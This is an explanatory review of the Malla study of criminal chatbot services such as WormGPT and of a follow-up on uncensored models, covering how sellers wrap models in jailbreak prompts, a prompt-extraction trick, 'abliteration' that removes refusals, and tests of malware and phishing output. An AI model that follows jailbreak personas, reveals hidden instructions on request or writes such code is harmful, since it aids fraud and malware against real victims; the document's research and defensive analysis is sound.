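# Malla: the study that measured criminal language-model services such as WormGPT

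## What is a Malla, and how did the researchers find 212 of them?

A Malla is an application built on a large language model and offered for malicious uses such as writing malicious code, drafting phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords) or producing scam websites. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) formed the name from "malicious LLM applications". The four researchers, all at Indiana University Bloomington, gathered 212 Mallas in 2023 and presented their results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

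A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next words, and at sufficient scale it can also answer questions, write letters and produce working computer code. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer an API, which lets outside programs send requests to their models and receive answers. The companies also give their models safety training, which uses human feedback to teach them to decline requests for, say, ransomware, and some run a separate filter on the output. A jailbreak prompt is text, often a piece of role-play, that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. An uncensored model can answer such requests without a jailbreak because its makers never added safeguards or somebody removed them.

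### WormGPT

WormGPT, the most famous product of this sort, was on sale before the researchers had a word for it. *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's review of the criminal market for the security company Trend Micro, reports that a user called "Last" announced in March 2023 that WormGPT was in development. The announcement appeared on Hack Forums, a large English-language site with a busy trade in cybercrime tools, and sales began there in June. Krebs on Security (2023), the reporter Brian Krebs's site, quotes the advert, which promised an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff".

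Press attention followed in July, based on little evidence. The email-security firm SlashNext got access to WormGPT and asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a reprint of the firm's blog post, calls the result "remarkably persuasive". SlashNext based that judgment on one email and didn't compare it with one written by a person. The Record repeated the phrase in the headline of *By criminals, for criminals*.

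By August the seller, Last, was backing away from the original pitch. In an interview published by Krebs on Security on 8 August, the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer behind the account said WormGPT had roughly 200 paying customers and described new blocks on subjects such as ransomware and financial crime. A post on WormGPT's Telegram channel shortly before had read, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" (blackhat means criminal hacking). But as recently as late July, Last had told a forum member that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

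Sancho and Ciancaglini report that sales stopped the same day. *Dark AI tools*, an investigation by another security company, Outpost24, dates the closing announcement to 9 August. The seller blamed media exposure, and Outpost24 notes that Krebs had just published the seller's real name. In the farewell message, the seller conceded that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak. WormGPT had been on sale for about six weeks, since the first advert on 28 June.

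### From seller to user

WormGPT was sold in a way that Lin and colleagues found to be typical. A seller takes a model, either a commercial one reached through its API or an uncensored one, and wraps it in an application, which can be little more than a chat window with a fixed jailbreak prompt behind it. The seller then puts the application online. BadGPT had its own web domain, while the seller of XXXGPT kept a demonstration copy on Poe, a site owned by Quora where anybody can build and share a chatbot based on existing models. The seller advertises on underground markets and forums. A buyer follows an advert to a storefront, pays, often in cryptocurrency, and types requests, and the application returns code, emails or web pages. The researchers assume that the seller has no more access to a commercial model than any ordinary customer, so it takes very little to turn an idea for a Malla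 into a product.

Lin and colleagues divide Mallas into Malla services, which are sold for profit, and Malla projects, which are free and open to anyone on public hosting platforms such as Poe and FlowGPT. The team searched for services and projects in different places and used different criteria to include them, which matters for nearly every total in the paper.

### The search for services

The researchers searched nine underground sites for 145 keywords related to language models, which they took from a search-keyword tool. Five of the sites were marketplaces on the anonymising Tor network, and four were forums, including Hack Forums. The team chose sites that trade in malicious code and other cyber products and excluded those devoted to illegal drugs. The search covered the period from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023, and found 13,353 listings. The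 researchers used GPT-4 to make a first selection, then checked the text and images by hand.

Only 25 of the 13,353 listings, about one in 530, advertised a Malla, and they appeared on five of the nine sites. The ratio isn't a market share, since the listings collected depended on the keywords and scrapers, but it hardly suggests that criminal chatbots had flooded these sites. The search could also have missed some Mallas because it did not cover Telegram, where sellers promoted both WormGPT and a rival called FraudGPT, or Exploit, the Russian-speaking forum where WormGPT went on sale in mid-July.

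The 25 listings advertised 14 services, and the team obtained working samples of nine, buying seven and getting free copies of two. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to deal with them. The team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency, through websites that promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared, but nothing arrived. Forum users also complained of paying for WormGPT and receiving nothing, and others called FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD scams.

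The researchers' payment for WormGPT may not have gone to its makers. Outpost24 reports that on 21 July 2023, Last told customers that the project had no website and that anyone selling it outside two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. That September, Kaspersky's *WormGPT-mimicking phishing scams surface on the Darknet* (2023) described sites that appeared to sell fake access, some of which charged before opening a "trial version". Lin and colleagues don't date their payment, but they found a WormGPT storefront still open in June 2024, ten months after the announced closure, and an imitator may well have been running it.

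Either way, the study never tested the services that had made headlines. Its findings on how well services worked come from the nine others, most of them obscure. Sancho and Ciancaglini had found only promotional material for FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, and doubted that they were new language models at all. The Indiana team's failure to obtain them fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. The same two analysts had also listed WolfGPT, XXXGPT and Evil-GPT as possibly fake, but the team obtained all three, and they answered prompts, whatever the quality of the answers. So the market had real products as well as adverts with no product behind them, and a buyer reading the adverts would have had trouble telling which were which.

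The study involved buying from criminals. The institutional review board at the researchers' university, the committee that vets research involving people, approved it. With the board's counsel, the team drew up rules for contacting sellers. The researchers always asked for a free copy first and bought nothing from a seller who supplied one. They did not try to unmask sellers. They followed published guidance on sting operations and argued that the benefit to society far outweighed a small added risk of harm, citing earlier studies that had bought illicit goods to learn how a market worked.

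### The search for projects

The projects came from Poe and FlowGPT. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract 73 search terms from the adverts for services, then entered them into the platforms' search functions. This returned 749 chatbots, 575 on Poe and 174 on FlowGPT. To pick out those intended for malicious use, the researchers ran each chatbot's title, description, welcome message and visible prompt through a text classifier, which flagged 571 of them, 417 on Poe and 154 on FlowGPT.

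The classifier was a strange choice for the job. Its maker, michellejieli, trained it on 14,317 Reddit posts to recognise text that is "not safe for work", meaning inappropriate or unprofessional (*Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*). It marks one sample sentence on its page, "I see you've set aside this special time to humiliate yourself in public", as unsafe with a score of 0.999. A filter like this detects rudeness and sex, not crime in particular, so it would keep a foul-mouthed role-play character and could well discard a politely worded phishing assistant.

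The next step tested whether the flagged chatbots would produce criminal material. The team had collected 45 malicious prompts from screenshots in the sellers' adverts. Of these, 35 were for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. The team gave each prompt to the flagged chatbots three times and kept a chatbot as a Malla project if at least one of the three answers was usable, meaning code that compiled, an email that a broad audience could read, or a web page that a browser could run. This left 198 chatbots, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

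One usable answer is a low bar when a chatbot gets so many attempts. The dataset holds 26,730 answers from the projects, which is exactly 198 chatbots times 45 prompts times three attempts, so each chatbot had 135 chances. If a single success was enough, which is how the paper reads, a chatbot that gave a usable answer once in a hundred attempts would still qualify about three times in four (1 − 0.99^135 ≈ 0.74, treating the attempts as independent). This is a worst case, since almost two thirds of the flagged chatbots failed, nearly all of the 198 carried a jailbreak prompt, and the projects on average succeeded much more often than that. Lin and colleagues report no such test of the 178 chatbots that the classifier passed over, or of a random set of ordinary ones, so nobody can tell how much the projects differed from other chatbots.

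For these tests the team used one registered account, stayed within the daily query limits and deleted the chat history after each session. It then reported its findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. In November 2023 Poe asked for the names of the projects, but FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. The team found no clear evidence that its reports had caused the removals.

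### What the totals count

Of the "212 real-world Mallas" described in the abstract, only 14 (6.6%) were for sale on underground marketplaces, which the abstract mentions immediately after that figure. The other 198 were public chatbots that the researchers classed as malicious by testing them. The study does not show that anyone used one of these chatbots in a crime.

The same mixture sits inside the most quoted percentage in the paper, that 93.4% of Mallas can generate malicious code. The sum behind it is

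(184 projects + 14 services) / 212 = 93.4%.

The 184 are projects that produced usable code at least once in the team's trials. The 14 are all the services that advertised code generation, including the five the team never obtained. Advertised and tested capabilities therefore count equally. Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, repeated the figure as the share of Mallas examined that "offered the capability for malware generation", without noting that some of those capabilities were only advertised.

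Separating the two groups barely changes the percentage, since 184 of 198 is 92.9%. The larger problem is that the researchers chose projects that could do at least one of three malicious tasks, and 35 of the 45 prompts asked for code, so a high score for code was almost guaranteed. The 184 projects are about a quarter of the 749 chatbots that the search first found. The shares for phishing emails (41.5%) and scam websites (17.5%) also combine the two groups, and include 80 and 31 projects respectively.

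### Growth and usage

Lin and colleagues also argue that the trade was growing fast. The first advert, for a service called CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 within July and August. These numbers are small, and many of the listings came from one seller. The paper's average of 1.27 listings for each of 11 sellers cannot be right for 25 listings (it matches the 14 services), and the paper attributes 11 of the 25 to a single unnamed seller on two markets, Abacus and Kingdom. Its references include an advert for DarkBERT on Abacus and one for DarkBARD on Kingdom, and Outpost24 traced both products to one reseller, "CanadianKingpin12", who also offered FraudGPT. If this is the same person, a good part of the summer's growth came from one trader advertising products that the researchers never saw working. Adverts can also stay up after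 a service stops working. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 were still up, but only four of the nine sampled services could still be used.

The first Malla project on FlowGPT dates from 27 February 2023, and the number of projects rose sharply in April and September. (Poe does not show when a chatbot was created.) But FlowGPT itself had only started on 7 February, according to *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of the platform's adult chatbots. Nearly everything on a site that new is growing, and the Malla study doesn't compare the rise in projects with the rise in chatbots overall.

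FlowGPT displays how often people have used each chatbot. The Malla projects averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 other popular chatbots that the team picked by hand from the main page. Lin and colleagues saw this gap as a sign of "the alarming extent of LLM misuse in the cyber threat landscape".

The usage counter can't support that reading, because it records only that somebody used the chatbot, whether for ransomware, an erotic story or a joke. A jailbroken chatbot will do all of these, and the researchers had chosen the projects partly with a classifier trained to spot unseemly text. In May 2024, Li and colleagues collected 376 FlowGPT chatbots that had the "not safe for work" tag and at least 1,000 conversations each. These averaged 70,343 conversations. Role-playing characters were the most common of the four types, which also included "do-anything-now" bots, named after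 a famous jailbreak. The later date and the minimum of 1,000 push that average up, so it can't be compared directly with the 10,603. Still, the popularity of such material offers an ordinary explanation for heavy traffic to chatbots without limits.

Li and colleagues also read 307 conversations that users had made public, and found sexual, violent and insulting content in both the users' messages and the replies. Users chose which conversations to share, and someone assembling a phishing campaign would have good reason to keep theirs private.

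## Which language models ran behind the services?

Most of the chatbots sold under criminal brand names ran on OpenAI models. Lin and colleagues identified eight backend models, which produce the answers under whatever name the buyer sees. OpenAI made four (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003) and Anthropic made two (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k). Small developers built the other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, on Meta's Llama models and released them for download.

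Of the 198 free projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, 14 used Claude-instant, six used GPT-4, two used Claude-2-100k and two used Pygmalion-13B. All but the two Pygmalion-13B projects therefore ran on a commercial model with safety training, which a jailbreak prompt had to get around. Lin and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 "appears to be particularly susceptible" to such prompts. The count alone doesn't show this, because they don't report how many of the ordinary chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT also ran on GPT-3.5. They also offer two other explanations for its wide use, that GPT-3.5 came without the query limits of other models and that more ready-made jailbreak prompts existed for it.

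The paper's list of "uncensored" models includes OpenAI's own Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, alongside Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI. The label fits how the two Davinci models behaved. They returned malicious code when the sellers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed them buyers' requests without a jailbreak. Four of the nine services the team sampled ran on uncensored models, and three of those four used a product that OpenAI sold to any developer.

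### How the team identified the models

The models behind some services were easy to identify. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which named the model. BadGPT ran on a website, so the researchers read the traffic between their browser and its server. XXXGPT's demonstration copy was hosted on Poe, where the hosting page shows the model, and the researchers found the backends of all 198 projects on the same kind of page. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreak prompts sold without a model. The paper gives no backend for them, but a chart in Lin and colleagues' conference slides labels five of the nine services as GPT-3.5, which must include these two.

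| Service | Backend model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page |
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | GPT-3.5 | Chart in the slides |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | Source code |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | Source code |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | Seller's claim, classifier |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic, classifier |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Seller's claim, download link, classifier |

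On this reckoning eight of the nine depended on OpenAI.

DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT were harder, because a seller with a private server can hide what runs behind it. For these the team trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers. The researchers took the 20 prompts that asked for malicious code in Python or in no particular language. They put each one to six candidate models (GPT-3.5, Davinci-002, Davinci-003, Luna AI, Pygmalion-13B and an open model called GPT-J) at 21 temperature settings, six times each. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. That makes

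6 models × 20 prompts × 21 settings × 6 repeats = 15,120 queries,

of which six failed, leaving 15,114 answers. Existing tools turned the prose and the code in each answer into lists of numbers, and a neural network learned to match those numbers to a model.

The researchers tested the network by five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the answers and testing it on the rest, then repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. Precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that about 87% of its attributions to a model were correct and that it recognised about 87% of the answers a model had written.

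That figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy. The team sent each prompt to each model 126 times, so if they split the answers at random, which the paper doesn't specify, nearly every test answer closely resembled some of the training data. The paper also doesn't mention using a jailbreak to collect GPT-3.5's training answers, whereas a service built on GPT-3.5 would normally use one, and a jailbreak changes how the model writes. The bigger limitation is that the classifier has to choose one of six candidate models, so it would have misidentified any service that ran on GPT-4, Claude or an open model outside the six.

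The classifier named Davinci-003 for DarkGPT, GPT-3.5 for EscapeGPT and Luna AI for FreedomGPT, and all three agreed with the clues the team already had. Random picks would match all three only once in 216 tries (6 × 6 × 6), so the classifier was clearly doing better than guessing. The reliability of each attribution depends mainly on the clue that supports it.

The evidence is strongest for EscapeGPT. Its traffic contained one field naming GPT-3.5 Turbo and another naming a jailbreak. When the researchers tried to extract its hidden instructions, they got back a persona that closely resembled a published jailbreak. This evidence contradicts the seller's claim to offer an uncensored model. FreedomGPT's makers named a model called Liberty, and the download link in their public code led to Luna AI. The link is useful because it identifies a specific model, though a classifier with only one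 Llama 2 model to choose from could easily confuse Luna AI with a related model. For DarkGPT, the researchers had only a statement on the chat page. The service stopped working after OpenAI withdrew Davinci-003, which is consistent with DarkGPT having used that model. But the paper gives no date for the failure, and its explanation of the failure assumes the attribution is correct.

According to Lin and colleagues' guide to the study's data and code, reviewers could rerun the classifier in about 20 minutes of computing time. A rerun confirms the calculation but can't show what was on a seller's server in 2023.

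Nobody ran even this check on WormGPT, and the Indiana team never received a working copy to test. The claim that it used GPT-J, one of the classifier's six candidates, rests on its seller's word. The seller told Krebs on Security that the service had used GPT-J since its launch, but declined to discuss where its models came from. GPT-J is a free model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the commercial models of the time. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says only that WormGPT was "reportedly" built on GPT-J.

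### The jailbreak prompts

Lin and colleagues collected 182 jailbreak prompts. Three came from services and 127 from the pages of 143 projects that displayed their instructions. The remaining 52 came from 54 of the 55 projects that hid theirs. The team obtained those with a known trick, asking the chatbots to set their instructions aside and repeat the text they were given at the start.

A chatbot might invent instructions instead of revealing its real ones, so the researchers tested the method on the 143 projects whose instructions they could already read. It worked on 133 of them (93%). On scales where 1.0 means identical, the recovered texts scored 0.88 for spelling and 0.83 for meaning. The texts recovered for the 52 hidden prompts are therefore probably close to the originals but not exact copies.

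The 182 may not all be jailbreaks, because the team treated any built-in instructions it found in a Malla project as the project's jailbreak prompt. It counted such prompts for 197 of the 198 projects. These must include at least one of the two projects that ran on Pygmalion-13B, which according to the paper doesn't need a jailbreak prompt.

To judge what the paid prompts were worth, the team tested 744 public jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 with a request for malicious code. Ninety-six still worked. Combining these with the sellers' malicious prompts produced 3,908 answers containing code, which the researchers compared with 146 from the services. They measured Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two pieces of code share divided by the number that appear in either, which ranges from 0 (no shared elements) to 1 (the same elements).

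The closest matches for both MakerGPT and XXXGPT were very similar, at 0.84. In one pair, the paid and free code differed only in the comments, which are notes programmers write for human readers. Buyers of either service could evidently have got some of the same programs for free.

The gap between the average similarity scores is smaller. Code from the five services in the main comparison averaged between 0.20 and 0.26 against code from free prompts, and between 0.17 and 0.19 against code from other services. The gap in the highest scores is weak evidence, because a pool of 3,908 answers offers many more chances of a near-perfect match than a pool of 146. The result also doesn't hold for every service, although the paper says it does. WormGPT's code, taken from screenshots in its adverts, was slightly closer on average to other services' code than to code from free prompts. Still, when WormGPT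 closed, its seller conceded that a well-known jailbreak could match it.

### When the models disappeared

WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI shut down the models they rented, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. BadGPT and EscapeGPT were also gone by March because their websites had closed. CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT remained.

OpenAI announced the shutdown on 6 July 2023 as part of a clear-out of older models, not as a move against criminals, according to *Deprecations*, its record of withdrawn models. (The record lists the pair as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The later davinci-002 is a different model.) WolfGPT went on sale that month and Evil-GPT in August, so their buyers were paying for products whose end date was already public.

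The sellers could have tried to keep the three services running. OpenAI told developers to switch to a successor, which it called a "drop-in replacement", and this meant changing the model's name in each request. Lin and colleagues don't report whether anybody tried this, or whether the successor would have written the same code.

The other hosted backends have since closed too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Instant as retired on 6 November 2024 and Claude 2 on 21 July 2025. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to close on 23 October 2026 and no longer lists them among its upcoming shutdowns. Only Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI can't be shut down this way, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

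The hosting platforms had less effect. Months after the researchers' reports, 86.3% of the projects on FlowGPT and 69.6% of those on Poe were still available. Poe, the one that had asked for names, lost more than twice the share of projects that FlowGPT did. Poe may have removed some, but it's impossible to tell without knowing how quickly ordinary chatbots disappear from each site. XXXGPT's demonstration copy stayed on Poe throughout, from July 2023 to March 2024.

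### Would the proposed remedies work?

In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that model companies add the collected prompts to the filters that screen requests and answers, and use them in safety training, pairing each with a proper refusal. They also proposed that companies offer well-guarded models by default and keep uncensored ones for vetted users. They said hosting platforms should enforce clear rules, which FlowGPT lacked for Pygmalion-13B. They also said web shops and payment services such as Sellix and BTCPay Server, where the sellers had their storefronts, should watch for such sellers.

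Much of this was sensible when eight of nine services relied on OpenAI, because one company could have cut off nearly all of them. It works less well once sellers or buyers can download a model. Three of the four researchers later studied that problem with Zichuan Li. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models.

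The site held about 700,000 models, too many to test. The team gathered 17,104 candidates, most of them by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", along with 1,309 datasets used to train them. It then drew a graph in which each point is a model or dataset. A line joins two points when one derives from the other, for instance when a developer trained a model further on a dataset, merged two models or compressed one to run on a smaller computer. A model's links can be a reason to suspect that it lacks safeguards. For example, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it does show that the developer trained the model on a dataset of harmful material.

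A graph attention network, a neural network designed for such graphs, does the sorting. It starts from a list of numbers *h* summarising what each page says, then computes a new list for each point *v* from those of its neighbours *u*:

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here W is a table of weights learned in training, and α(v,u) sets how much neighbour *u* affects the new list for *v*. A final step uses that list to classify *v* as censored or uncensored. On 2,436 models the team had already labelled, the method was right 98.9% of the time, against 74% for a plain keyword search. But those labels also came from what developers had written about their models, so this score measures how well the method predicts the labels from descriptions and relationships between models.

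The researchers tested 84 models classed as uncensored and 22 classed as censored by sending them 55 harmful requests. On average, the uncensored models answered 69% of the requests and the censored ones 23%. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. The researchers reported that all 84 models were confirmed as uncensored, but they gave no threshold for this, and the group still refused almost a third of the requests, so it had some limits. The gap between the groups is wide enough to show that the label reflects a real difference in behaviour.

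About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of others on the list, which leaves roughly 2,950. The definition of "uncensored" covers any model without proper safeguards, whatever its purpose. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model that the French company Mistral released without safety training for other developers to build on. GPT-J and smaller related models from the research group EleutherAI also count. Seven releases from Mistral and EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads in the study (72.6 million of some 179 million), so the download figures mostly reflect use by ordinary developers.

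Even with those deductions, the follow-up undermines much of the 2024 advice. A filter at OpenAI can't check requests to a model on somebody's own computer, and users of such a model don't need jailbreak prompts that a filter could catch. Safety training can also be removed. The team found 548 models made by "abliteration", a technique that locates the pattern of internal activity behind a model's refusals and deletes it without retraining. In the models tested, it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 13% to 68%. Restricting uncensored models to vetted users would mean recalling files that anybody can copy, and a third of the 11,598 models had already spread to five other sites.

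Lin and colleagues now want hosting sites to look for uncensored models themselves. Hugging Face acts on user reports, and had put its adult-content label on only 16.5% of the models. However, a site that adopted the study's definition of "uncensored" would have to act against Mistral-7B and GPT-J as well as models built for writing malware. The researchers notified six sites and report that two promised improvements: OpenCSG, which hosted 2,473 of the models, and WiseModel, which hosted one.

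The follow-up also searched Hack Forums and two other underground forums for 1,124 model names. Out of 16,106 listings, 32 concerned uncensored models, and these listings named 61 such models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications, including WormGPT and another service whose sellers claimed to use GPT-J. (Elsewhere the study says that GPT-J reportedly powered EscapeGPT as well, but doesn't mention that the 2024 paper had traced EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5.) Erotic role-play was a leading use, along with malicious code and hacking. It was also the most common service on 52 commercial websites running on these models: 37 offered it, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The study classes all of this as malicious. Much erotic fiction is legal, but some isn't, and the researchers found that many of the sites had characters users could steer into sexual material about children.

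In the other 12 forum listings, experienced users explained how to set up a private substitute for WormGPT or FraudGPT at home. One shared a script for a free "DarkGPT" and recommended four models to run it on. A criminal who follows these instructions uses neither a Sellix storefront nor an OpenAI account, so those companies can't cut off access.

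## What did buyers get for their money?

The nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained cost from 78 cents for 50 messages to $150 for a copy of the program. Price was a poor guide to quality, as some of the cheapest services wrote better code than some of the most expensive. None of the nine wrote a working attack on the one real program the team set up as a target.

### How the team scored the answers

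The researchers scored the services with 31 of the 45 prompts they had taken from sellers' adverts. These were the 21 that asked for malicious code in Python, C or C++, the five for phishing emails and the five for phishing websites. They sent each prompt three times, which gives 63 code answers, 15 emails and 15 websites per service. Each answer went through up to three checks.

The format check asked whether the answer contained the right kind of thing at all. It looked for simple patterns, such as a block of code or, for emails, a word like "Subject:", "Dear" or "Hello". (A refusal that began with "Hello" would pass.)

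The quality check depended on the task. Code had to compile, meaning that standard tools could translate it into a form a computer can run. Websites had to be valid, meaning that they opened in Chrome and Firefox. Emails had to be readable, with a score of 12 or less on the Gunning Fog Index, which is

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A score of 12 corresponds roughly to the last year of an American high school. The index favors short words and sentences, so it doesn't measure whether an email is convincing.

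In the last check, VirusTotal, a site that checks files and links with many security products, scanned the code and websites, and a spam filter called OOPSpam scanned the emails. The evasion rate is the number of answers that passed the earlier checks and the scan, divided by all the answers for that task. A service can therefore have a low evasion rate because scanners caught its code or because the code never compiled.

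When the team tested Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI directly, 47% of Pygmalion-13B's answers and 17% of Luna AI's contained code that compiled. Their evasion rates were also 0.47 and 0.17, because VirusTotal flagged none of the programs that compiled. 87% of Luna AI's emails were readable, but its evasion rate for emails was 0.13, or two out of 15.

### Price and quality

| Service | Price in 2023 | Result in the tests |
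|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Among the best at code |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Evasion rate of 0.52 for code |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Close to Luna AI: little usable code, no valid websites |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | No success in the exploit test |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | No success in the exploit test |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Among the best at code; working websites that passed the scan |
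| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Some textbook exploits that worked |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | Evasion rate of 0.19 for code |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Best at phishing emails |

Evil-GPT cost a one-time $10 and BadGPT cost $120 a month, yet Evil-GPT's evasion rate for code was nearly three times as high. With 63 answers from each service, the rates work out to about 33 evasive programs for Evil-GPT and 12 for BadGPT. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although the answers came from 21 prompts repeated three times, which is less informative than using 63 different prompts.

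The underlying models may explain part of the difference in how well the services performed, since BadGPT used GPT-3.5, which needed a jailbreak, and Evil-GPT used Davinci-003, which did not. But EscapeGPT also used GPT-3.5 and did well, so the jailbreak prompt probably mattered too.

Lin and colleagues suggest that prices depended on how a service was built, with those using jailbreak prompts costing less than those using specially trained models. That fits CodeGPT and MakerGPT, but not XXXGPT, a jailbreak prompt that cost $90 a month, or DarkGPT, which charged less than two cents a message for one of OpenAI's models. Sellers also competed on price, and EscapeGPT was advertised as performing better than WormGPT for much less money.

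Users consistently praised four services, none of which charged a monthly fee: Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT. The praise for FreedomGPT is hard to reconcile with its results, but its users may have wanted something other than malicious code. Some reviewers on a criminal forum may also have been friends of the seller.

The free projects on Poe and FlowGPT were poor substitutes for the paid services when used for phishing. Their emails contained an average of almost 11 words that the spam filter recognised as typical of spam, compared with about three in WolfGPT's. More than half of their responses to requests for a phishing website were refusals on ethical grounds, which means that many of their jailbreaks worked only some of the time.

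These scores describe 2023 products, which ran on models that newer ones have since replaced, so the ranking of the nine services is now mainly of historical interest. TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reports that the security company Netskope saw major improvements in code quality when it moved from older models to GPT-5.

### What a clean scan means

Code that compiles may still not work. For Python, the team used codeop, which checks a program's syntax but doesn't run it. A program that calls a nonexistent library or connects to the wrong address would pass.

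The scan is weaker evidence than the word "evasion" suggests. Antivirus products rely heavily on recognising code that resembles known samples, so they may not flag a newly written program. A harmless new program would normally get a clean result too. Lin and colleagues also warn in their guide to the data that the scores can change when somebody reruns the tools on another date.

Code could pass a scan because it was harmless, so two security professionals spent four days examining 30 programs and 30 websites that had passed every check. Half came from services and half from projects. Four of the programs only handled text and did nothing malicious. The other 26 included programs to delete files, steal browser cookies or give an attacker remote control of a computer. Three of the websites were also harmless, including an empty personal page. The other 27 imitated the sites they were meant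 to.

So most of the programs that passed were at least intended to do harm. The review covered only 30 programs, so the true share of harmless ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. It also assessed only what the code was for, and a program with a criminal purpose can still fail against a protected computer.

### The exploit test

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a specific software flaw. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for exploits demonstrating two publicly documented flaws in VICIdial, a system for running call centres. Both flaws allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the software expects ordinary text. The team installed a vulnerable version of VICIdial on its own machine and tested the generated code against it.

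The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled. None of the 22 changed the database or revealed any of its data. Only five even attempted an SQL injection. Eight printed a description of the flaw, eight fetched the web page that described it, and two went after some other kind of flaw. (These add up to 23, so the paper must have counted one program twice or made a slip.)

The prompts were partly to blame. They came from the sellers' adverts and asked for a program that "demonstrates" a flaw, followed by a link to its public record. Printing the record is a lazy but fairly literal answer. Both flaws date from 2022, and the training data for GPT-3.5 and Davinci-003 ended in 2021, so those models had little to go on. The test was a fair trial of what the adverts promised a beginner, but a skilled buyer could have pasted in the technical details and corrected the code over several attempts,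 which the team didn't try.

The researchers then added 17 compiled programs for a third flaw, a buffer overflow in a Siemens product, in which overlong input spills into parts of memory where it doesn't belong. They had no Siemens device to attack, so they entered the attack text from all 39 compiled programs into an easier target, WebGoat, a training site built to be broken into. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT.

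An earlier draft of the paper, written before the team had access to the vulnerable version of VICIdial, used WebGoat alone. It reported that seven of 125 answers (5.6%) had "successfully exploited" the flaws, six from XXXGPT and one from BadGPT. When the researchers were later able to test the real software, none of the answers worked against it. WebGoat is deliberately vulnerable to textbook attacks so that people can learn them, so the seven successes show that two services could reproduce a textbook technique.

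The evasion rate is not a good measure of attacking ability. XXXGPT and BadGPT both scored poorly for code, but they were the only two services to get anything past WebGoat's weak defences.

### Could people spot the phishing?

Lin and colleagues compared AI-written phishing with older phishing, which SlashNext had not done, but their comparison did not include WormGPT. They recruited 100 American adults for $1 each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. After removing 11 who finished in under two minutes and six who left questions blank, they had 83 participants.

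Each participant saw nine emails and nine websites, drawn at random from a pool of 90 of each. A third of the pool came from Mallas, and another third was phishing from before the release of GPT-3.5. The rest was genuine, and its emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron. Participants said whether each item was phishing by answering "Yes", "No" or "Sort of". The share of "Yes" answers was as follows.

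| | Malla phishing | Older phishing | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 78.05% | 69.32% | 37.2% |
| Websites | 72.93% | 57.92% | 44.81% |

The paper reports 39.20% for genuine emails but gives the count as 93 out of 250, which is 37.2%. A count of 98 would give 39.20%, so one of the two numbers is a misprint.

People recognised Malla phishing more often than the older kind, contrary to what headlines about WormGPT implied. The result is firmer for websites, where the gap is 15 percentage points. For emails, the gap is just under nine points: people recognised the phishing in 192 of 246 judgements of Malla emails and 174 of 251 judgements of older ones. That gap would be a little over two standard errors if the judgements were independent, but they weren't, because each person judged several emails and several people judged each email.

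Participants also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails and almost half of the genuine websites for phishing. They knew they were looking for phishing, and it made up about two thirds of what they saw. People going through their own inboxes are less suspicious, so 78% is not an estimate of how many would recognize these emails as phishing in daily life.

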